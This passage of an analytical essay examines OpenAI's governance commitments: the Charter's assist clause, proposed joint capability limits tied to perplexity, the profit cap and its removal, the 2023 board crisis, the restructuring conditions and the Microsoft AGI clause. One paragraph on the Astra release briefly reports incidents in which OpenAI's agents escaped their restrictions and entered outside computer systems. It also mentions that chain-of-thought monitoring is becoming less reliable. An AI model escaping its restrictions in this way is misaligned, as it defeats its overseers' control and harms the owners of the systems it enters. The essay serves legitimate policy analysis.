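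Six months later OpenAI published a new set of principles without the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under resilience, he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". As in the Charter, OpenAI accepts that it may need to wait and work with rivals. But the new passage is a prediction with no stated trigger, and OpenAI would resume its own work afterwards, whereas the Charter committed it to stop competing and help a rival build AGI.

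Desmarais took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may well be the company's intention, but OpenAI still has the Charter on its website and describes it there as the principles it uses to carry out its mission. Altman's post neither mentions the Charter nor withdraws it. In a policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work. The company therefore has two sets of principles, and only the older one contains the promise. Altman had pledged to be open about such changes, but he gave no reason for leaving the promise out.

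As attorney general, Jennings could probably enforce part of the Delaware condition. She legally represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, in OpenAI's case all of humanity, so she can act where ordinary members of the public cannot. If OpenAI announced that it no longer followed the Charter, she could argue that it had broken a condition of her approval. She has said publicly that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

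She would have a much weaker case if OpenAI kept the Charter online and concluded that no rival qualified. She would have to show that the directors had read a vague clause unreasonably or in bad faith, and much of the evidence would concern other companies' secret models. OpenAI could also argue that it agreed to use the Charter's principles, one of which is "long-term safety", but not to carry out every sentence beneath them. That reading seems strained for a clause that says "we commit", but not absurd. Not For Private Gain, which welcomed the condition, acknowledges that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and it is not there.

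A court is also unlikely to order OpenAI to assist Anthropic, because the two companies would first have to negotiate an agreement that might be illegal. An attorney general could more realistically press the nonprofit's directors to consider whether the clause applies and to record their reasons.

### Slowing down together

In 2026 OpenAI's leaders began to favour a different response to the same fear, in which all the leading labs slow down and none drops out. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had already suggested that labs agree on shared safety principles and ways to reduce the pressure to race. By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, was writing with more urgency. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had "shared safety bars", meaning standards that a lab must meet before it continues development. He wanted authorities to make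 these standards mandatory, and auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them. In the meantime, he wrote, OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". OpenAI can keep this promise without anyone else's agreement, but "as needed" lets OpenAI alone decide when it applies.

On 22 November Pachocki proposed a way to define the trigger. Developers would commit not to pass a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. For example, they might first have to find a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less.

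Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it wasn't trained on. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and 0.76 to about 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, or roughly 50%, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

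A numerical limit would be much easier to apply than "comes close to building AGI" if labs could agree on how to measure it, but that would be difficult. Pachocki reported scores on OpenAI's internal code, which other labs do not have, and he acknowledges that labs train and test on different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief objected that labs' scores are not directly comparable.

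Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training, especially teaching models to reason. A lab could therefore stop at an agreed perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable. Pachocki recognises this weakness, which is one reason to include other measurements, but the labs would then have more to negotiate.

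Altman endorsed the idea as a way to further the White House Accords, under which he said labs had agreed to establish safety standards. He and Brockman then broadened it on 30 November, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but labs would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would "matter a lot".

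OpenAI's directors would find it much easier to agree to joint limits than to act on the Charter's promise, because the company would not have to judge a rival's values or give up its business. The limits would also apply to a careless lab, which the Charter does nothing to slow down. But they depend on nearly every leading developer joining, whereas OpenAI could act on at least half of the Charter's promise immediately.

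A private agreement on such limits would raise its own antitrust problems. Competitors who agree to restrict what they develop may be restricting output, one of the concerns Felstead identifies with lab cooperation. This is partly why Pachocki's preference for mandatory standards makes sense, since labs following a government rule face much less antitrust risk than labs following a private agreement. So far, though, OpenAI has offered a proposal for others to join or enact and has not committed to stopping at any particular score.

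OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to agree on much less than the Charter promises. They ran a pilot evaluation exercise together in 2025 and later reached the contract stage of a deal to test each other's models for safety. They then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). That article appeared on an investment site and relies on a summary of other reporting.

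Ehsan suggests several possible reasons the deal failed. A tester learns where a competitor's model is weak, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. It may also expose the company it tests to legal risk. Musk, who suggested a similar idea, warned that a lab would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had raised the alarm and the model then caused harm. These reasons are guesses, but they would apply more strongly to the Charter's promise, because under the testing deal each lab would have kept its business and received the same access in return.

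## OpenAI's profit cap and the nonprofit board's power to enforce it

OpenAI has promised to help a safer rival that is close to building AGI. In 2019 it also planned for its own success, promising that investors' returns would be limited and that the rest would belong to the OpenAI nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors were responsible for enforcing this promise.

### The 2019 structure

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company that could raise more money than donors would give by selling stakes to investors, and grant stakes to employees. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Each investor negotiated a cap on returns in advance, and everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment. OpenAI expected to negotiate lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress.

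The cap was a plan for dividing the wealth AGI might create. If one company's machines could do most paid work, its owners might become richer than any shareholders in history. Under a fixed cap, the public's share, held by the nonprofit, grows as total payouts grow, whereas an ordinary shareholder's percentage stays the same. Suppose a company owes its investors at most $100 billion in total. The nonprofit gets half if the company pays out $200 billion, and 99% if it pays out $10 trillion.

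The cap applied once an investor's returns reached a set sum, so it didn't need a definition of AGI, but the sum was high. Fortune (2026) reports that Khosla Ventures, a first-round investor, put in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, which would normally buy 5% of a company. Its cap was $5 billion, 100 times its investment. A 5% stake is worth that much when the company is worth $100 billion, or $200 billion if later investment has diluted the stake by half. By late 2025 OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, and it had still not declared that it had built AGI. The oldest caps were starting to matter before OpenAI had reached the outcome they were designed for.

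OpenAI also tried to keep investors out of decisions about their own payouts. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, adds that the company clearly warned investors that it might never make a profit and could spend all its cash on research. But the caps were terms in private contracts, which the company and an investor could renegotiate. OpenAI had said at the start that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

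### A ceiling that rose by 20% a year

OpenAI agreed to lower multiples with later investors. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that pieced together the public record, notes that Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round. Microsoft is the best-documented case because its figures came out in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit.

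In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent Microsoft's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a $13 billion investment, or about seven times the money. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that $92 billion was Microsoft's "target redemption amount". The nonprofit would receive the residual profits only after all the investors had received their targets, so the projected figure was also the cap on Microsoft's return. According to a footnote that GeekWire reported from the trial, the amount would rise by 20% a year from 2025, plus inflation adjustments.

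Leaving inflation aside, the ceiling after *n* annual increases is $92 billion × 1.2ⁿ, so it doubles about every 3.8 years. If Microsoft received nothing in the meantime, its ceiling would reach $191 billion after four increases and $570 billion after ten. After fifteen, it would exceed 100 times the original investment, the multiple OpenAI had allowed its first backers for taking a much bigger risk.

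David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay all the capped claims in full. The nonprofit's capped claim, which it received in return for technology it had transferred to the company, was $6 billion, about 2% of the total. Its main potential gain was whatever OpenAI earned above $275 billion.

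If OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion all at once before any increase in the targets, $725 billion would have been left over for the nonprofit. If everyone's targets had risen at the same rate as Microsoft's, the remainder would have been $430 billion after four increases. After eight, the targets would have totaled $1.18 trillion, leaving nothing above the caps.

Even with the annual increase, most of the money would still have gone to the nonprofit under the cap if AGI had produced enormous profits quickly. But the nonprofit's share now depended on speed, so directors who chose a long delay for safety would have cost the nonprofit a lot of money. On targets of $275 billion, the first increase alone was worth $55 billion.

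Microsoft's position was reasonable, because a dollar in ten years is worth less than a dollar today and few investors would accept a fixed ceiling on a payout that might take decades. When Musk's lawyer remarked that $92 billion was "not bad", Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the result could as easily have been zero or negative. But OpenAI had advertised the cap as a protection for the public, and it did not announce that this protection would weaken every year. Two news outlets reported the 20% rule in 2023, and the forum post found no acknowledgement of it from OpenAI.

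### The board's test in November 2023

A profit cap only works if someone enforces it when investors and staff would rather have the money. That was the job of the nonprofit's directors, who used their strongest power in November 2023 when they dismissed the chief executive. The dispute was not about the cap or whether OpenAI had built AGI, but it showed how limited the board's authority was when the people it governed objected.

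On 17 November the board voted 4–0 to fire Altman, relying in part on a report by Sutskever, a director and the chief scientist. In the report, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely, according to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial. Other former directors gave similar reasons, including Altman's resistance to the board's oversight, in testimony quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

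By the next day, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers preparing paperwork for a new company to take in Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Hundreds of employees said they would leave for Microsoft. Five days after the firing, the board reinstated Altman. Sutskever, who voted in favour, testified that he had feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI, and called his change of vote "a Hail Mary". Helen Toner, another director who had voted to remove Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer made the staff's threats to leave much more credible and "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission.

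Microsoft then had a say in who replaced the directors. On 21 November, while negotiating his return, Altman texted with Microsoft's executives about possible board members. GeekWire published the names in May 2026, during the trial. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, who had ties to Amazon, because Google and Amazon compete with Microsoft in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

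Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Smith thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was "too risky", but Altman asked the executives whether they could accept him, and Summers became a director. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his own suggestions. Asked why he had suggested nobody with a background in safety, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the challenge. OpenAI says Microsoft has never controlled it. That seems formally right, since the outgoing directors appointed the new ones and Microsoft held only a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024. Still, it is odd for a charity's largest commercial partner to discuss who should supervise the business it has invested in.

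The directors were entitled to dismiss Altman, they agreed unanimously, and no court or contract made them take him back. They gave way because staff threatened to resign. This can be read as a failure of nerve by a board whose power was sound, but holding out might have achieved very little. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same research there without a nonprofit in charge or a cap on profits. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have decided that a weakened board was better than one overseeing a company that had lost most of its staff.

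The other reading is that the directors used their power badly. They said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid", and Nadella testified that he never got a more specific explanation. He called their handling of the firing "amateur city". Nadella was not neutral, since Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, but his criticism has some merit. The board asked hundreds of employees to accept Altman's removal without telling them what he had done. Fewer of them might have threatened to leave if the board had explained its reasons and prepared them.

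Bad handling probably explains why the revolt was so large, but even a better-run board would have been vulnerable because OpenAI depended on people who could leave and on a partner rich enough to hire them all. Critics alleged in a 2025 petition that employees had backed Altman to protect their financial stakes. In its letter, OpenAI called this an "outrageous claim" with no support. Whatever the employees' motives in 2023, a fight over the cap itself would have given them and investors a direct financial reason to make the same threat.

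Within months, the new board added five independent directors, strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy, and set up a whistleblower hotline. These changes may have made the board more competent, but they did not reduce OpenAI's dependence on its staff and investors.

### What the nonprofit got for giving up the cap

By 2024 the cap had become an obstacle to raising money. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because the company couldn't offer ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a new structure. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), with the nonprofit reduced to a minority shareholder that ran charitable programmes. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025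 that the nonprofit would stay in control, but that it would still remove the caps.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit received 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received roughly 27%. The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has described the extra equity as "significant" but has not disclosed the amount.

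Whether this was a good trade for the public depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion payout, a 26% stake would give the nonprofit $260 billion. Under the 2023 terms, it would have received $725 billion with no cap increases, but nothing after eight. At $5 trillion, the stake would be worth $1.3 trillion, while the old terms would have left the nonprofit about $3.8 trillion even after eight increases. To close that gap, the warrant would have to add about half the company to the nonprofit's stake. These figures somewhat overstate what the nonprofit would have received under the old terms, because the $275 billion total dates from 2023 and leaves out later investors, whose caps OpenAI has not published.

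The nonprofit therefore gave up the most in the case the cap was designed for, where AGI makes one company extremely rich. In return it got a large stake that has value even if profits are modest or slow. OpenAI would add that investors might not have funded AGI on the old terms, and that a right to most of an enormous profit is worth little if the company can't raise the money to earn it. That is a fair argument for changing the cap but a weaker one for dropping its principle altogether, since OpenAI could have offered ordinary shares up to some very high value and reserved a growing portion of anything above it for the nonprofit. The warrant does a little of this, but outsiders can't tell how much.

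Nobody has reported that the nonprofit ever received any profits above the cap. OpenAI and its investors loosened the cap in 2023 and removed it in 2025, before any payment to the nonprofit came due.

### The attorneys general's conditions

California and Delaware focused on keeping the nonprofit in charge of safety and did not insist on a replacement for the profit cap. They set similar conditions for not opposing the restructuring, including one that preserved the Charter.

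On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, but on everything else they still balance it against stockholders' interests. The two kinds of decision will often be hard to tell apart. Releasing a dangerous model is plainly a safety issue, but lobbying against a safety law might count as ordinary business, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering it. Money could also still influence safety decisions, because the nonprofit spends its wealth on its mission, and a director could argue in good conscience that a profitable release serves the mission by funding it.

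The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has the most important power. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, it can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the risk thresholds in OpenAI's published safety policy would allow the release. A separate contract with the PBC gives the committee the right to approve safety and security actions. This right may cover training as well as release, since the committee also oversees development, but its exact scope depends on that contract and on a September 2024 board resolution, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish.

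The states also tried to address the conflict facing directors who sit on both the nonprofit's and the PBC's boards, since they supervise the company on behalf of humanity while helping to run it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend the PBC's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. The nonprofit had a year to ensure that at least one more director served only on its board. Directors with both roles must take annual training on their duties.

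In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation put two more business leaders, David Vélez and Robin Vince, on both boards. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and in government, to the nonprofit's board and the committee, and gave him only an observer's seat at the PBC. That satisfied Delaware's version of the condition about seven weeks before the deadline. California's version refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which might mean someone already on the board had to give up a PBC seat. Most of the nonprofit's directors still sit on both boards.

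The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, but shareholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes are proportional to ownership and the nonprofit opposes a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Investors would find that difficult, and they couldn't choose the replacement, but they might try if a director blocked a very profitable product.

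The 21 days' notice required for a change of mission is also required for a change of control, a reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorneys general must also be told in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, though the memorandum doesn't specify how many days in advance. Notice gives the attorneys general time to investigate and go to court, but it doesn't give them a veto. The nonprofit must pay for any experts California hires to review a transaction covered by the 21-day rule. The nonprofit keeps control only as long as it keeps its special shares, and its own board can decide to give them up.

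Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit managed the whole business and could in principle have put the mission first in every decision. It now has clearer powers over a smaller area, and two public officials can enforce written terms. Not For Private Gain calls the result inherently contrary to OpenAI's mission, but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. Lawrence Cunningham, a governance scholar at the University of Delaware, was more positive and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he liked to see a PBC used this way. Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit, testified that its mission was "still front-and-center" and that access to a wider range of investors made it more likely to succeed.

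### Has the committee ever stopped a release?

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise the full board, with Altman as one of its four members (OpenAI, 2024). That September, Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair. The Decoder reported that the committee could then delay a release "along with the full board". The states' conditions describe the power as the committee's own, which would let it delay a release even if most of the board wanted to go ahead.

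No public evidence shows that the committee has halted a release. In November 2025 Kolter said it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed one, because its proceedings are confidential. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) also quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and a prominent critic of OpenAI. Calvin was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter, but thought the commitments might turn out to be "words on paper".

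In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the development of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. This was the best opportunity to see how the committee works in practice, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the company's safety policy and does not mention the committee. The committee may have been closely involved, or management may have acted before the committee needed to.

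OpenAI released Astra in September. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article relaying TechCrunch's reporting, states that the committee has the final say on such releases, so it presumably approved this one or chose not to object. The release followed several incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions and entered outside computer systems. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI did not answer when asked what he thought of its response to them.

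A committee that never blocks anything may still be effective, because managers who expect it to refuse an unsafe model will fix the problem before asking. But from outside, it would look the same as a committee that approves everything. Its members are part-time directors supervising thousands of employees, and Not For Private Gain argues that without full-time staff and outside experts it could become a rubber stamp. The same group worries that the warrant will bias the committee towards speed. The nonprofit's extra shares depend on the share price rising tenfold in 15 years, or about 16.6% a year, and a long delay could prevent that. The incentive may be weaker now that OpenAI's value has risen so quickly. In September 2026 it was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*, although some of that increase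 comes from new investment rather than a higher share price. Altman also said then that OpenAI would not go public until it could make confident safety claims about its models, since shareholders might press it to put their expectations first.

Christiano's appointment gives the committee a member who takes the danger very seriously. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three. Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's confidential proceedings make that hard. Not For Private Gain wants the attorneys general to require the committee to record its reasons for each important safety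 decision in writing. California's attorney general already has the right to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and could ask for such records there, even if the public never sees them.

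## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract, 2019 to 2023

In addition to the cap on investors' profits, OpenAI had an AGI clause that limited what its largest investor, Microsoft, could do with its technology. Microsoft had a licence to use and sell OpenAI's models, but the licence excluded AGI. If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft would keep its licence to the older models but have no right to the new one.

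### What OpenAI licensed in 2019

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed the money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but wrote that this "would mean changing our focus". It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", implying that it would keep AGI itself.

FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, summarises the contract that gave Microsoft its first licence, the Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement. Microsoft would build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and become OpenAI's only cloud provider. In return, Microsoft got the exclusive right to commercialise one model for one year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. Because the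 licence was so narrow, Microsoft gave up very little by agreeing to exclude AGI from it.

The contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit at the trial. It is 36 pages long and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to a Verge item reproduced in Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This definition is almost identical to the Charter's, so it has the same gaps.

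The contract differs from the Charter in one respect, perhaps by accident: it refers to "a system" rather than "systems". OpenAI therefore could not count a model that writes software, another that drafts contracts and a robot that repairs roofs together. One system would have to do most valuable work, which makes the trigger harder to reach and so favours Microsoft. But this protects Microsoft only weakly, since a company can put several models behind one interface and call the result a system.

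The clause also needs a date for AGI's arrival, because it treats technology developed before AGI differently from AGI itself. In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive at a "discontinuous moment" but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*. If that is right, any line between the last pre-AGI model and the first AGI is somewhat arbitrary, even if both companies apply the definition honestly.

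### Who decided, and what Microsoft would lose

In 2023, OpenAI stated that the six directors on its nonprofit's board would determine when it had "attained AGI", and that an AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023) quotes the passage, which gives Microsoft no vote.

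Unlike the stop-and-assist clause, this clause gave the directors a financial reason to find that the trigger had occurred, because that finding would free OpenAI's best technology from its largest commercial partner. Microsoft therefore had to worry that the board would declare AGI too early, though it could presumably have sued if that happened. American courts generally require a party with this kind of discretion to use it in good faith, but the definition was so loose that an honest board could have defended a wide range of answers.

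Microsoft would have kept its licence to the earlier models and could have continued selling products built on them. It would also have kept a good deal of knowledge. Over its three deals with OpenAI, Microsoft gained the right to place 20 full-time employees there, and eventually one for every ten OpenAI employees, according to the Piedmont Exedra's report of Nadella's testimony. It also gained a part in "major decisions" affecting how OpenAI commercialised its technology. Engineers would still have known how OpenAI trained its last pre-AGI model, and much of that knowledge would probably have helped in building the next one.

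The AGI system itself would have been off limits to Microsoft. Nadella testified that Microsoft's early agreements gave it no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI. The exclusion from "other commercial terms" presumably also let OpenAI run the system on another company's cloud. Microsoft would probably still have received profits from AGI, up to its cap, because its financial stake came from investment agreements and not from the licence. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a 2023 passage in which the columnist Matt Levine imagined this outcome, with OpenAI's board building a superintelligence, paying investors their capped return and saying "bye".

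The clause was incomplete as a safety measure because it withheld AGI from Microsoft without keeping it off the market. As OpenAI described the exclusion, the company could still sell AGI itself, license it to Amazon, or offer it to Microsoft again at a higher price. The clause left the nonprofit's directors free to decide what to do with AGI, so safety depended on their judgment.

OpenAI was in a better legal position than DeepMind to enforce its terms. The nonprofit signed the 2019 contract alongside its business, and Microsoft owned neither, so Microsoft could not replace the directors and have them sign a release. But OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft, which had built the supercomputer that trained its models and was its only cloud provider. To keep AGI from Microsoft, OpenAI might first have had to ask Microsoft to keep running it, or find enough computing power elsewhere.

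### Why each side signed

OpenAI's reason was straightforward: the clause let it raise money without promising AGI to its main investor.

In 2017, Microsoft's executives mostly doubted that AGI was coming, according to emails released at the trial and described in The Indian Express' *How Amazon may have pushed Microsoft into backing OpenAI years before ChatGPT*. A year earlier, Microsoft had sold OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Altman now wanted about $300 million worth, at list prices, to train a team of bots for the video game Dota 2. Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. Kevin Scott, the technology chief, was also unsure what Microsoft would get from the deal. Harry Shum, another executive, had visited OpenAI about a year before and had seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". But the executives also worried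 that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon", whose cloud business competed with Microsoft's.

When the companies first negotiated the clause, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about it because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information. Some executives also reportedly considered the clause arbitrary and unenforceable. The definition was vague, but "unenforceable" seems too strong. The contract could work without a precise definition as long as OpenAI's board had the authority to decide whether AGI had been achieved, and a court might well have upheld an honest decision.

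Microsoft and OpenAI could both be pleased with the clause because they held such different beliefs about how likely AGI was. Suppose exclusive rights to AGI would be worth $500 billion. If Microsoft puts the chance of AGI at 0.1%, giving up those rights costs it $500 million in expectation. If OpenAI puts the chance at 20%, keeping them is worth $100 billion. The bargain depends on this disagreement, so as AGI becomes more plausible, Microsoft will want the rights back, and by then it may have much more leverage.

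### The profit test added in 2023

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021 and agreed to invest $10 billion more in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The companies amended the contract each time. According to FindLaw's copy of the ruling, Microsoft promised more supercomputing and received broader rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. Microsoft had access to the technology through 2030 and began building OpenAI's models into its own software, such as its Copilot assistants. As a result, the AGI clause now put a large part of Microsoft's product line at risk, rather than a one-year licence.

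In 2023 the companies added a second test, "sufficient AGI". The public learned of it in December 2024, when The Information reported on documents OpenAI had given to investors. The test required systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. The report, as quoted by Willison, put those profits at about $100 billion.

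The threshold looks less arbitrary when compared with the caps on Microsoft's returns. According to the ruling, Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on its 2021 investment and, initially, $60 billion on its 2023 investment. These caps total $92 billion, so if the threshold counted all three investments, most of that money would go to Microsoft. In effect, Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI had technology that could pay Microsoft its maximum return.

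According to a 2025 WIRED report, Microsoft also gained the right to approve any finding of sufficient AGI, while OpenAI's board could find on its own that a system was AGI.

### Did OpenAI have to pass both tests?

WIRED published two accounts of the contract in 2025, and they differ on when Microsoft would lose access. In one, Microsoft would lose access if OpenAI's board found that a system met the Charter's definition of AGI. In the other, the system also had to pass the profit test.

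Other reports disagree in a similar way. In its coverage of the companies' later negotiations, The Information described a finding by OpenAI's board that it had reached AGI as the only risk to Microsoft's access. But The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which relays earlier reporting by The Information, describes a two-part definition under which the systems had to outperform humans at most valuable work and also produce about $100 billion for early investors. The article also cites a source who said Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If that source was right, neither a board finding nor the two-part definition could have ended Microsoft's access to that technology.

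The definition in the 2019 contract fits the first account because it contains no profit requirement, but it does not settle the question for later years because the companies added a profit test in 2023. Two sources provide some evidence that the board could still act alone. OpenAI's public statement in 2023 mentioned only the board's decision. A requirement that outside experts confirm AGI was introduced in October 2025, and TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* presented it as the end of OpenAI's freedom to declare AGI unilaterally.

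The second account makes more sense of the bargain, however, because Microsoft would have gained almost nothing from a veto over the profit test if OpenAI could cut it off by passing the capability test alone. The documents behind the $100 billion figure were also written for investors, who needed to know when a major partner might lose its rights, whereas OpenAI's public statement was a short summary. OpenAI therefore probably had to pass both tests after 2023. The main alternative is that the tests controlled different rights. For example, the board's finding might have removed a new system from Microsoft's licence, while sufficient AGI might have ended some other obligation, such as sharing revenue.

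The difference would matter a great deal for a very capable but only moderately profitable system. For example, OpenAI's board might find that a new system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, while OpenAI forecasts that it will generate $40 billion in profit.

| | If the board's finding is enough | If OpenAI must pass both tests |
|---|---|---|
| The new system | Microsoft has no right to use or sell it | Microsoft may use and sell it through 2030 |
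| Earlier models | Microsoft keeps its licence | Microsoft keeps its licence |
| OpenAI's choices | It can withhold the system, sell it alone or negotiate a new licence | It must share the system with Microsoft, although its board considers it AGI |
| Microsoft's investment | It can presumably still collect profits up to its cap | It can still collect profits up to its cap |
| The likely dispute | Whether the system is really AGI | Whether $40 billion is the right forecast |

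In the first column, Microsoft loses the technology even though OpenAI's own forecast is $60 billion short of what it might owe its early investors. Microsoft would understandably want a second test before investing another $10 billion.

In the second column, OpenAI has a strong reason to revise its forecast. If the $40 billion consists of $4 billion a year for ten years, OpenAI could reach $100 billion by counting 25 years instead, without improving the system. It could also add the profits from its existing products, since the reported test refers to "systems" in the plural. Microsoft, which would compete with OpenAI by selling the same system to many of the same customers, could reply that nobody can forecast AI profits 25 years ahead and that competition will soon force prices down.

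### The bar on Microsoft building AGI itself

WIRED also reported in 2025 that the contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own. The companies' next agreement, in October 2025, supports this. Pulse 2.0's *Microsoft and OpenAI sign new $135 billion partnership agreement* lists Microsoft's right to pursue AGI independently or with other partners among the new terms, which suggests that Microsoft did not have that right before.

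OpenAI had good reason to want the bar on Microsoft building AGI itself. Microsoft had OpenAI's models, its know-how, some of its working methods and more computing power than OpenAI could buy. Without the bar, Microsoft could have used these to build its own AGI, and its exclusion from OpenAI's AGI would have meant much less.

A ban like this is hard to apply because companies train better chatbots and early versions of AGI in much the same way. Microsoft could have trained a very large model and truthfully described it as an improvement to its office software. OpenAI would then have had to prove what Microsoft was aiming for, or persuade a court that training a model of that size counted as pursuing AGI whatever its purpose.

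Together, the bar and the exclusion meant that if OpenAI declared AGI, Microsoft would lose access to the best system in the world and have no comparable programme of its own. Keeping Microsoft out of the race helped OpenAI's mission by removing a well-funded competitor, but it also removed a company that could have stopped OpenAI from controlling AGI alone, the outcome its founders had said they feared.

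### Profit as a test for AGI

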